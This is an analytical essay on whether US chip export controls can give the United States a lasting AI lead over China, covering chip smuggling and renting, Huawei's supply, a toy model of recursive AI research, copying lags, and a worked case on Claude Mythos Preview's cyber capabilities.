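Renting is probably the larger source, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows its size. King set a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents from deals that journalists and companies had made public. For an upper bound, she took the 20 million sold and subtracted chips that went to China, to companies that do not rent out compute, and to the leading American laboratories, leaving about 9 million that anyone might rent. She thinks the true figure is close to the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million is not far from that bound. Much of that million comes from projects in Southeast Asia,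 including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented compute for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a distant data centre. This seems wrong, or at least overstated, because training needs fast links between the chips inside a data centre, and the distance to the engineers matters much less. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

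If the November 2026 rule on remote access ended all of this renting, China would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. Without the rented compute, the American advantage at the end of 2025 would have been about ten to one. On paper, the rule's threshold is low enough to end the renting, since supplying a million H100s at 750 per data centre would take more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

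The rule will probably do less in practice. An operator that already serves Chinese customers can apply for a licence, and the Commerce Department may grant it. An operator that fails to get one faces limits on future chip purchases but keeps the chips it has, so the threat is much weaker for companies that do not plan to expand. The Vanguard USA reports that the department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, but no case has yet tested whether it would. After the tightening in May, some Chinese commentators told Asia Times that Chinese companies in Southeast Asia would suffer in the short run and then find other ways to get the chips.

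Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule will require overseas data centres serving companies from China and other restricted countries to identify their end users. King and ChinaTalk both complained that nobody collects this information for the US government. If operators report honestly, the rule could at least show the government within a year how much compute Chinese companies rent.

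Leakage on this scale does not refute the second premise, because even with every smuggled and rented chip included, China had less than a sixth of the compute available elsewhere at the end of 2025. But without leakage China would have had only about half as much compute, so enforcement matters almost as much as the rules.

### How fast Chinese supply can grow

The third premise, that substitution comes too late, depends first on what Chinese factories can make. Estimates differ partly because analysts look at different parts of a chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, focuses on the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC made only Ascend dies, it could produce tens of millions a year, which seems like more than enough.

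Each die also needs memory, which is in short supply. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The chip estimate turned out low compared with Epoch AI's figure of 800,000, largely because the stockpile of foreign memory was bigger or lasted longer.

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the consultancy Futurum, places China one generation behind in memory, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT is shipping in 2026 roughly the kind of memory that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in 2024. Epoch AI places China two generations behind. Volume matters more for the compute gap, and CXMT started 2026 with very little.

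Epoch AI expects that volume to grow quickly, reducing Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because Nvidia is moving to newer TSMC processes while SMIC stays on its old machines. As the memory control becomes less effective, the tool controls imposed since 2019 become the main limit. Huawei plans to respond by stacking layers of circuits, but its first Ascend chip built that way is due in 2030, and Nvidia plans to do the same in 2028 on a better process.

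Even a very fast Chinese expansion would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia in 2030. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. In another case, Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028 and reaches only 11% of Nvidia's output that year.

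The third premise therefore looks sound if the critical window closes by 2030. The main risk to it is a technical surprise, and SMIC has already surprised experts once. Such a surprise could be a way to run AI models with far less memory bandwidth, or Chinese EUV machines arriving several years ahead of schedule.

### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on its technology. Developers who build on its chips also learn its software, CUDA, and each year of use makes it harder to switch. Huawei's rival system, CANN, is much less mature. When Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to put up with CANN's faults, report them and help fix them.

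Epoch AI is unsympathetic to Nvidia's conclusion but thinks this mechanism could be real. Scarce compute gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to get the most out of Huawei's chips. Their work exposes weaknesses in the software and gives Huawei early knowledge of how new models work. This helps Huawei improve the software, which then attracts more users. Chinese laboratories publish more of their designs than American ones do, which would help this process.

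China has not yet got far in replacing Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories are using more domestic chips, but according to Epoch AI they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China (2026) that leading Chinese models tuned for domestic hardware proved that China could make competitive AI systems at scale. The tuning is real, but it is better evidence about software than about scale. According to the same article, Huawei's output would be far below Nvidia's even on Nvidia's own numbers.

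Market forecasts seem to support Nvidia's argument more strongly. The brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Forkast (2026) reports another Bernstein projection, that domestic chips will grow from 17% of the market in 2023 to 55% in 2027 and that Chinese capacity will exceed Chinese demand by 2028. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

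But Chinese chipmakers' market share can rise even as China gets less compute. Suppose China buys 100 units of compute a year, 20 of them domestic. If a ban cuts the foreign supply from 80 units to 10 while domestic output doubles to 40, the domestic share rises from 20% to 80%, but total supply halves to 50 units. A supporter of the controls would point to the smaller total as a success, while a critic would point to the larger domestic share as substitution.

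The forecast that capacity will exceed demand by 2028 has a similar weakness, because demand depends on how many chips are available. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and McGuire thinks the main reason is that the Chinese companies cannot get the chips. If Chinese companies plan around a shortage, Chinese factories could meet their demand and still leave China with a small fraction of American compute. For 2028, Epoch AI estimates about one million H100 equivalents from Huawei and nearly 100 million from Nvidia.

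Supporters also answer that China would be building its own chip industry anyway. The government launched its state chip fund in 2014 and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 a year later, well before the controls, and Egan puts the fund's total at close to $100 billion. Beijing clearly wanted its own chip industry already, but that doesn't mean it would have had one as soon without the controls. State money could pay for factories before 2022, but it could not easily make Alibaba or Tencent buy a worse chip when a better one was for sale. By restricting sales of the better chips, the controls gave Huawei customers.

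In 2026 the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China for the first time, which partly tests Nvidia's claim that sales would keep China dependent. IFP had predicted that Chinese companies would buy large volumes, because China had no rival chip and had not restricted this one. McGuire had read Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as almost certainly a tactic to get something better. But when Washington offered the H200, Chinese regulators held most of the chips back. Asia Times describes officials pressing companies to choose domestic chips over both the H20 and the H200. So Beijing keeps pushing for domestic substitutes even when the United States eases its controls, which weakens Nvidia's claim. Beijing might be less determined, though, if Washington had never cut it off, and one year of looser rules cannot undo the effect of the earlier controls.

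*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open AI models, describes the rollout of Chinese chips as having "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened. The caution is warranted, because demand for AI chips soared everywhere in those years and Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 relied on foreign parts. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in breach of the rules, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Because those chips depended on leakage, they are little evidence of how quickly Chinese factories were learning.

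The chip and tool controls probably have opposite effects on Huawei. Chip controls send it customers, and tool controls limit how many it can serve. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, as IFP argues, an American chip sold to China adds to the country's compute without displacing a Huawei chip. That will hold for the next two or three years, while memory is short. Once Chinese factories can make more chips than buyers want at the current quality, the customers and software experience that Huawei gained from the chip controls will start to matter. That could happen at about the time the critical window closes.

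Egan, who favours keeping the controls, also worries that relying on them too heavily will encourage other countries to build supply chains outside American control. If the controls do speed up substitution by several years, most of the effect would come after 2030, when it would no longer threaten the third premise but would be one of the costs in the fifth. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 should still concern supporters, because its twelve million H100 equivalents in one year would be more than half of all that the main American designers sold between 2022 and 2025.

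## How a compute edge could become a research lead

The fourth premise is that once AI systems do most AI research, the side with more compute pulls ahead in capability. A chip advantage of about 11 to 1 would do little to create this lead if research speed hardly depended on chips, or if the slower side could copy the faster side's discoveries.

### How chips produce better software

In this debate, "software" means everything that improves an AI system other than more compute, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning after the main training run and better ways of using the finished model.

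Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers find a way to run a model with half the compute. The laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If they instead find a training method that needs half the compute, the laboratory can use its existing chips to train a more capable model, which does better research. In both cases the laboratory starts the next round with more research capacity without buying more chips.

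Most research compute has gone to experiments so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on the final training runs of its models and the other 90% on experiments. Chinese companies show similar proportions.

The share of compute that runs AI researchers is growing fast from a very low base. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI, not how much faster they work.

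### Whether the loop speeds up

Improving AI software adds research capacity, but it also uses up the easiest improvements. A number called r compares the two effects. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles, where one doubling is an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used r in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it in more detail.

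Once AI does the research, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the research effort available. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips, while if r is below 1, progress slows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

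Davidson and Houlden reach a median of 1.2 in six steps.

| Step | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in the training efficiency of image-recognition models, compared with growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Raise it, because efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Raise it again for fine-tuning and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
| Lower it, because compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
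| Lower it, because researchers would no longer get larger hardware with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Lower it, because returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The starting value of r comes from historical data, but several of the later adjustments are judgement calls, and changing one of them can reverse the conclusion. Without the increase for more capable models, r would be about 0.85 even before the last reduction. Davidson and Houlden put the plausible range for r at 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

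They then simulated what would happen after full automation if the lab's compute stayed constant. They found about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

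Sceptics of an intelligence explosion object that a million AI researchers are of little use without chips to test their ideas on. Davidson and Houlden's equation partly accounts for this. If 30 AI systems replaced each human researcher and each thought 30 times as fast, the laboratory would have 900 times as much research labour. With no extra chips for experiments, software would progress only about 15 times as fast under the equation.

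Even 15 may be too high, because the equation lets a laboratory make up for any shortage of experiments with more thought. Some ideas look good on paper but fail when someone trains a model with them. If that is common, extra thought stops helping beyond a certain point. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace compute with labour, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes a very fast takeoff, thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

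If research needs experiments in fixed proportion to ideas, an intelligence explosion is less likely but a compute edge matters more. A laboratory with 11 times the chips can test up to 11 times as many ideas, and its rival cannot close the gap through better thinking. If thought can largely replace experiments, an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware becomes more likely and a shortage of experiments hurts the rival less, though the rival would still have fewer AI researchers because they also run on chips.

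### A toy model of two unequal rivals

The following toy model is this reference's own simplification of equations like Davidson and Houlden's. A is the level of a country's software and C is its compute, which stays fixed. Research effort is C multiplied by A, because more chips and better software both allow more AI research. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = k C^a A^(1 − b + a)

where a measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. When software doubles, the extra effort multiplies its growth rate by 2^a and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^b. Progress therefore accelerates if a is larger than b, and r = a/b.

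If a rival has 1/K as much compute as the leader, the right-hand side is smaller by a factor of K^a at every level of software. The rival therefore goes through the same stages K^a times more slowly, whatever the value of r. With K = 11 and a = 0.5, the rival takes about 3.3 years to do what the leader does in one.

The value of r determines how much capability that delay is worth. In the table below, the leader's first software doubling takes one month, compared with the three months that Davidson and Houlden assume for recent doublings. They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so the last column treats eight software doublings as about one year of AI progress at the recent pace.

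| r | Leader's doublings after 12 months | Rival's doublings after 12 months | Gap, in AI progress at the recent pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | About 3 months |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | About 6 months |
| 1.0 | 12 | 4 | About 1 year |
| 1.2 | 19 | 4 | Almost 2 years |

The rival has barely begun, so its position is nearly the same in every row, while the leader's varies much more. At r = 2, the leader's software level in the equation becomes infinite after about six months, which only means that it would hit some real limit first. Davidson and Houlden include such a limit by letting r fall steadily to zero, which takes 44 doublings at their median estimate. If r starts at 1.2 and falls that way, the gap after a year is about 10 doublings instead of 15.

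The exponent on compute is as uncertain as r, and it matters for the length of the delay.

| What compute affects | Exponent | Slowdown with 11 times less compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments only, from the interviews for *AI 2027* | 0.22 | 1.7 times |
| Experiments only, at Davidson and Houlden's medians | 0.3 | 2.1 times |
| Toy model | 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| Experiments and AI researchers, at Davidson and Houlden's medians | 0.6 | 4.2 times |
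| Research speed proportional to compute | 1 | 11 times |

The lowest two values apply when people do the research, because a chip shortage doesn't change the number of human researchers. Once AI systems are the researchers, a shortage reduces research labour as well as experiments. Adding 0.3 for AI labour to the 0.22 from the interviews gives about 0.5, the value in the toy model.

If research speed scales with the square root of compute, large changes in compute have modest effects on speed. Smuggled and rented chips roughly double China's compute, so cutting off both would slow its automated research by a factor of only about 1.4. For the same reason, leaks in the controls would do limited damage to the American lead.

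National totals may also be the wrong comparison, since individual laboratories do the research. Suppose the leading American laboratory has a fifth of American compute and the Chinese government puts half of China's in one laboratory. An 11-to-1 national edge becomes 4.4 to 1 between the two laboratories, and research at the Chinese one is 2.1 times slower. But American laboratories together would still explore many more ideas, and some of those ideas would spread between them.

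The toy model assumes that both sides start level, that neither copies the other and that neither gets more chips. Dropping the first assumption changes the result only a little. If the rival automates its research four months after the leader, then a year into the leader's automated research the rival is nearly 10 months behind, compared with just over 8 months if they start level.

Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the model, a rival that starts level falls 12 months behind after about 17 months of automated research and 24 months behind after about 34. For this process alone to produce that lead by the end of 2028, automated research would have to begin by about mid-2027 for a 12-month lead, and would have had to begin in early 2026 for a 24-month lead.

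### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

AI research was not yet fully automated by September 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop was before full automation. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale. Doubling the effective compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that a given percentage increase in effort produces roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency.

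On those figures, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

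The even spread matters a great deal, because if the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. But labour is only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the total, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point. In a note on the paper, two of its economists, who work at the research organisation METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

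Anthropic's own figures suggest a stronger loop but don't establish how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues quote two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because an AI can write many unnecessary ones. The comparison of decisions is closer to the skill that automated research requires, but Anthropic chose the test and ran it on its own model.

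Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the loop can tighten so quickly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to switch to designing environments and feedback for the agents. Ding mainly argues that such changes would spread slowly through an economy or an army. They would spread much faster inside a few AI laboratories, which already have the people and the motive, so the example is stronger evidence against the value of a lead than against the loop itself.

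The loop could also speed up one kind of progress but not others. AI systems now beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The run then needs about half as much compute, and further work on that process saves almost nothing until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI might accelerate at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, without improving as fast at messier work. A compute edge would then bring a lead in those fields and perhaps a much smaller one elsewhere.

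A compute edge still has value when the research loop is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives its own threshold for self-amplifying research and finds that progress can be rapid below it, and that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. In the toy model, the rival is 3.3 times slower whether r is above or below 1. The 2026 evidence mainly helps estimate how much capability each month of delay is worth, and so far it favours the upper rows of the first toy-model table over the last row.

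### Copying and the measured lag

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise is how closely Chinese models follow American ones despite the gap in chips. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, although Chinese companies also keep some of their strongest models closed. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. It had earlier measured a lag of three months, or 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

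Direct comparisons between countries give similar results. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Moonshot was at least five months behind by these estimates. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 1.9-point gap between the two models. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap between open and closed models has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

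The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows open models about seven months behind on a test that asks them to reason about photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects warns that standard evaluations run models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on one index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show how long closing the nine-point gap would take.

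The compute gap alone implies a larger lag than the one observed. At the end of 2025, the rest of the world had six to seven times as much compute as China. If that ratio had held for three years and affected only experiments, with research speed proportional to experiment compute raised to the power 0.3, Chinese laboratories would have fallen about 15 months behind from a level start. They probably started behind, yet they trail by only four to eight months on most of these measures. The controls took time to work, so the ratio was probably smaller in the early years, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

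Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, that difference should produce a gap of about 16 ECI points. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 2 points lower. Ordinary progress in algorithms over those months would explain roughly 3 to 7 of the missing 14 points, depending on which estimate of the yearly rate is right. Something else explains the remaining 7 to 11 points, unless the compute figures are badly wrong.

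Anthropic attributes the small gap to China's talented researchers, its access to American chips and its "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. The developer of the stronger model has already done the research and run the failed experiments, so a company that distils the model can avoid repeating much of that computation. Ding calls Chinese dependence on distillation one of Anthropic's unfounded assumptions, but he gives no data against it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and its paper does not measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Published research and skilled engineering could explain much of why the gap is small.

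Suppose Chinese developers can reproduce whatever American laboratories had six months earlier. In the toy model, the compute edge then sets the lag for about the first eight or nine months, after which copying holds it at six. But a follower that stays six months behind can still fall much further behind in what its systems can do, because six months covers more progress when progress is fast. After a year at r = 1.2, a six-month lag amounts to about 12 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. At r = 0.7, it amounts to fewer than 3 doublings, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

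The cap may also loosen once research is automated. A developer can distil a model only if it can query it, and a laboratory whose best system is doing valuable research may keep that system to itself for months. Theft would get around this. If Chinese agents stole the leader's newest model, the two sides would be level again that day, but the Chinese laboratory could run fewer copies and experiments, so it would fall behind again at the same rate and have to keep stealing to catch up. Published ideas spread most easily, but American laboratories would have strong reasons to publish less.

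If copying holds the gap steady, the measured lag should stay near four months even as the difference in compute grows. If the gap depends mainly on compute, the lag should widen over the next year or two as American companies install their 2026 chips. The rise from three months to four fits the second explanation, but it is weak evidence because it is small relative to the margins of error.

### If the takeoff needs more chips

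The toy model holds compute fixed, but real laboratories keep adding chips, and the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio between them and the 3.3-fold slowdown both stay the same.

The assumption matters more if software cannot advance far without new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, with yearly gains of about 2.5 times at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, training compute sets a ceiling on the capability that better algorithms can reach. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually stagnate, however many AI researchers it had. The ceiling would rise with the square of compute, so a rival with one-eleventh as much compute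 would have a ceiling 121 times lower, and stealing an algorithm would not raise it.

In that world, copying would do much less to close the gap, and chips would matter more. But the takeoff could go only as fast as factories supplied chips and AI companies earned or raised the money to buy them, so it would probably last for years. The critical window would stretch into the 2030s, giving Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

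Huawei's chips would still fall far short of replacing Nvidia's. At Huawei's 2026 output, about 4% of Nvidia's, a rival that depended on new Huawei chips alone would be 5 times slower in the toy model. In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, and the rival would be 2.4 to 2.9 times slower. Nvidia will probably make more in 2030 than in 2028, which would make the slowdown larger.

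## What a lead of one or two years would be worth

If the controls work as their supporters hope, the best American models in 2028 will be 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic illustrates the gap with Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, which can build working attacks on software without human help. With such a lead, an American advance of that size in 2028 would have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030.

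The fifth premise is that the benefits of such a delay outweigh the later drawbacks of the controls, either because the delay leads to a lasting advantage (the strong version of the argument) or because it gives time to prepare (the weak version).

### How a temporary lead could become a lasting one

The most direct route is continued self-improvement, in which the leader's AI systems keep improving their successors faster than the rival's do. For this to work, research speed must depend heavily on compute, the leader must keep its compute edge, and the rival must be unable to copy the results. In the toy model, a rival with an eleventh of the compute falls two years behind after about 34 months. If the edge shrinks after 2030, the leader would have to automate its research by early 2028 to build a two-year lead before then.

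Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that followers may never catch up if building models still takes enormous resources and AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. But he is referring to middle powers such as India and Japan, and he says that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, "is not a given". China would be much harder to leave behind because it already has strong laboratories and a chip industry.

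Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to widen into a lead across military technology, because advanced models will shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Whether it does depends on how much of the delay in those fields comes from a shortage of ideas. For example, a new missile might take four years to design and six to test, build and deploy. AI that cuts the design work to one year would reduce the total to seven years. If a rival gets the same AI two years later, its missile also arrives two years later, so the lead stays at two years unless the first missile lets its owner stop the second. The seven years needed to field the first missile is also far longer than any lead that supporters expect from the controls.

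Chip design is a partial exception, since better chips would speed up AI research and so lengthen the original lead. Improved designs for existing production lines could arrive fairly quickly, but new factories take years to build.

Cyber operations could produce results within weeks or months, because attackers and defenders can deploy new code over existing networks. The leader could repair its own systems or gain hidden access to the rival's. These gains would last only if they held up after the rival had a similar model, which it could use to look for intruders. New software also brings new flaws, so the work has to continue.

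The slowest route is through allies and markets. Anthropic describes a cycle in which an AI lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, its partners enlarge the market for American AI and help set international rules, and skilled researchers move to where the best work is. For these benefits to outlast the lead, customers would have to stay after Chinese products had caught up. Some could leave easily, since Perplexity, an American AI company, already lets subscribers choose the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, as Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI.

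Price also gives customers a reason to accept slightly older technology. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running one long simulated cyberattack. A run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far in the attack. A government that had built its data centres around American chips would find it harder to switch than a company that only rents access to a model, but building those data centres takes years.

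### Ding's objection from the history of technology

Ding thinks the whole schedule is wrong. He studies general-purpose technologies, which many parts of an economy can use and which keep improving over a long period. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he says they make an impact only alongside many complementary technologies. He thinks Britain industrialised faster than the Netherlands and France because iron machine-making and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy.

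Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, draws a general lesson from such cases. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread general-purpose technologies across their economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. He stresses the institutions that train people to use these technologies.

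Ding says the book found these long delays in more than ten general-purpose technologies. He and Allan Dafoe concluded in *Engines of Power* (2021) that armed forces took decades to electrify. The benefits came mainly in communications, transport and logistics, and much less from conspicuous weapons. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, a country with a two-year lead in models would have barely started to use them when the lead ran out.

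Ding also rejects Amodei's fear that China would pull ahead in military uses of AI if the two countries had equal models. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding's forthcoming study finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between industry and the armed forces. If he is right, an American lead in models is worth less than supporters think, and Chinese parity is less dangerous.

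Anthropic, by contrast, writes that when a new model brings a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, a government can put it into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding traced the support for this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks accounts of AI in drones are overhyped and that many problems remain before armies can use AI drones on a large scale. At most, the Ukrainian experience shows that an army at war can update its equipment quickly, not that it can reorganise its forces around a new technology as quickly.

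Industrial capacity may matter as much as organisation, because a lead in models doesn't by itself produce ships or shells. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder military power profoundly, but thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the severe decline of their defence industries.

The best reply to Ding is that AI can help spread itself. Electricity needed wires, motors and redesigned factories, whereas AI reaches users over existing networks. A capable system could also write the software that connects it to an organisation's records, test that software and train the staff. If recursive self-improvement continues, AI systems might take over whole jobs, leaving people with less to learn.

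Ding accepts that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies. In response, he points to the OpenAI experiment in building software with AI agents. Three engineers had to reorganise their work to make it succeed, and he argues that an entire economy or army will take much longer to do the same.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. The experiment involved one team and the agents available at the time, and better agents may need less supervision. None of the historical technologies Ding studied could help install itself, so his evidence cannot rule out AI spreading faster. But better agents would not automatically speed up military procurement or legal approval, or make commanders more willing to trust a machine.

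Ding's objection applies most strongly to the routes through weapons and markets. It applies less to self-improvement, which takes place inside a few laboratories, and to cyber operations, where a small team can use a new model without much reorganisation. It therefore weakens the strong version of the argument in most areas. It is less of a problem for the weak version, because governments don't need to transform their economies to write rules or test models. But if AI's effects arrive slowly, governments will have more time to prepare anyway, and the time gained from the controls will be worth less.

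### Claude Mythos Preview as a worked case

A short lead should matter most in cyber capability, and 2026 provided an example. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work, and its skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. AISI tested the model independently, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier leading models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

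Anthropic did not release the model generally but gave access to a group of companies and other organisations through Project Glasswing. The members included Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for them and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. It wanted these organisations to repair their code before this model or a similar one became widely available.

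Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Neither figure measures how many attacks the work prevented. Ding sees the Firefox results as both a warning and evidence that many of the Firefox maker's systems were already fairly well protected. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can find many of the same bugs without such models.

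Anthropic's exclusive position lasted only weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Chinese developers took longer, and estimates of how much longer depend on what the test measures. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, as roughly in the range of Mythos on targeted searches for vulnerabilities. On a broader set of tests, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier, none of which was Mythos.

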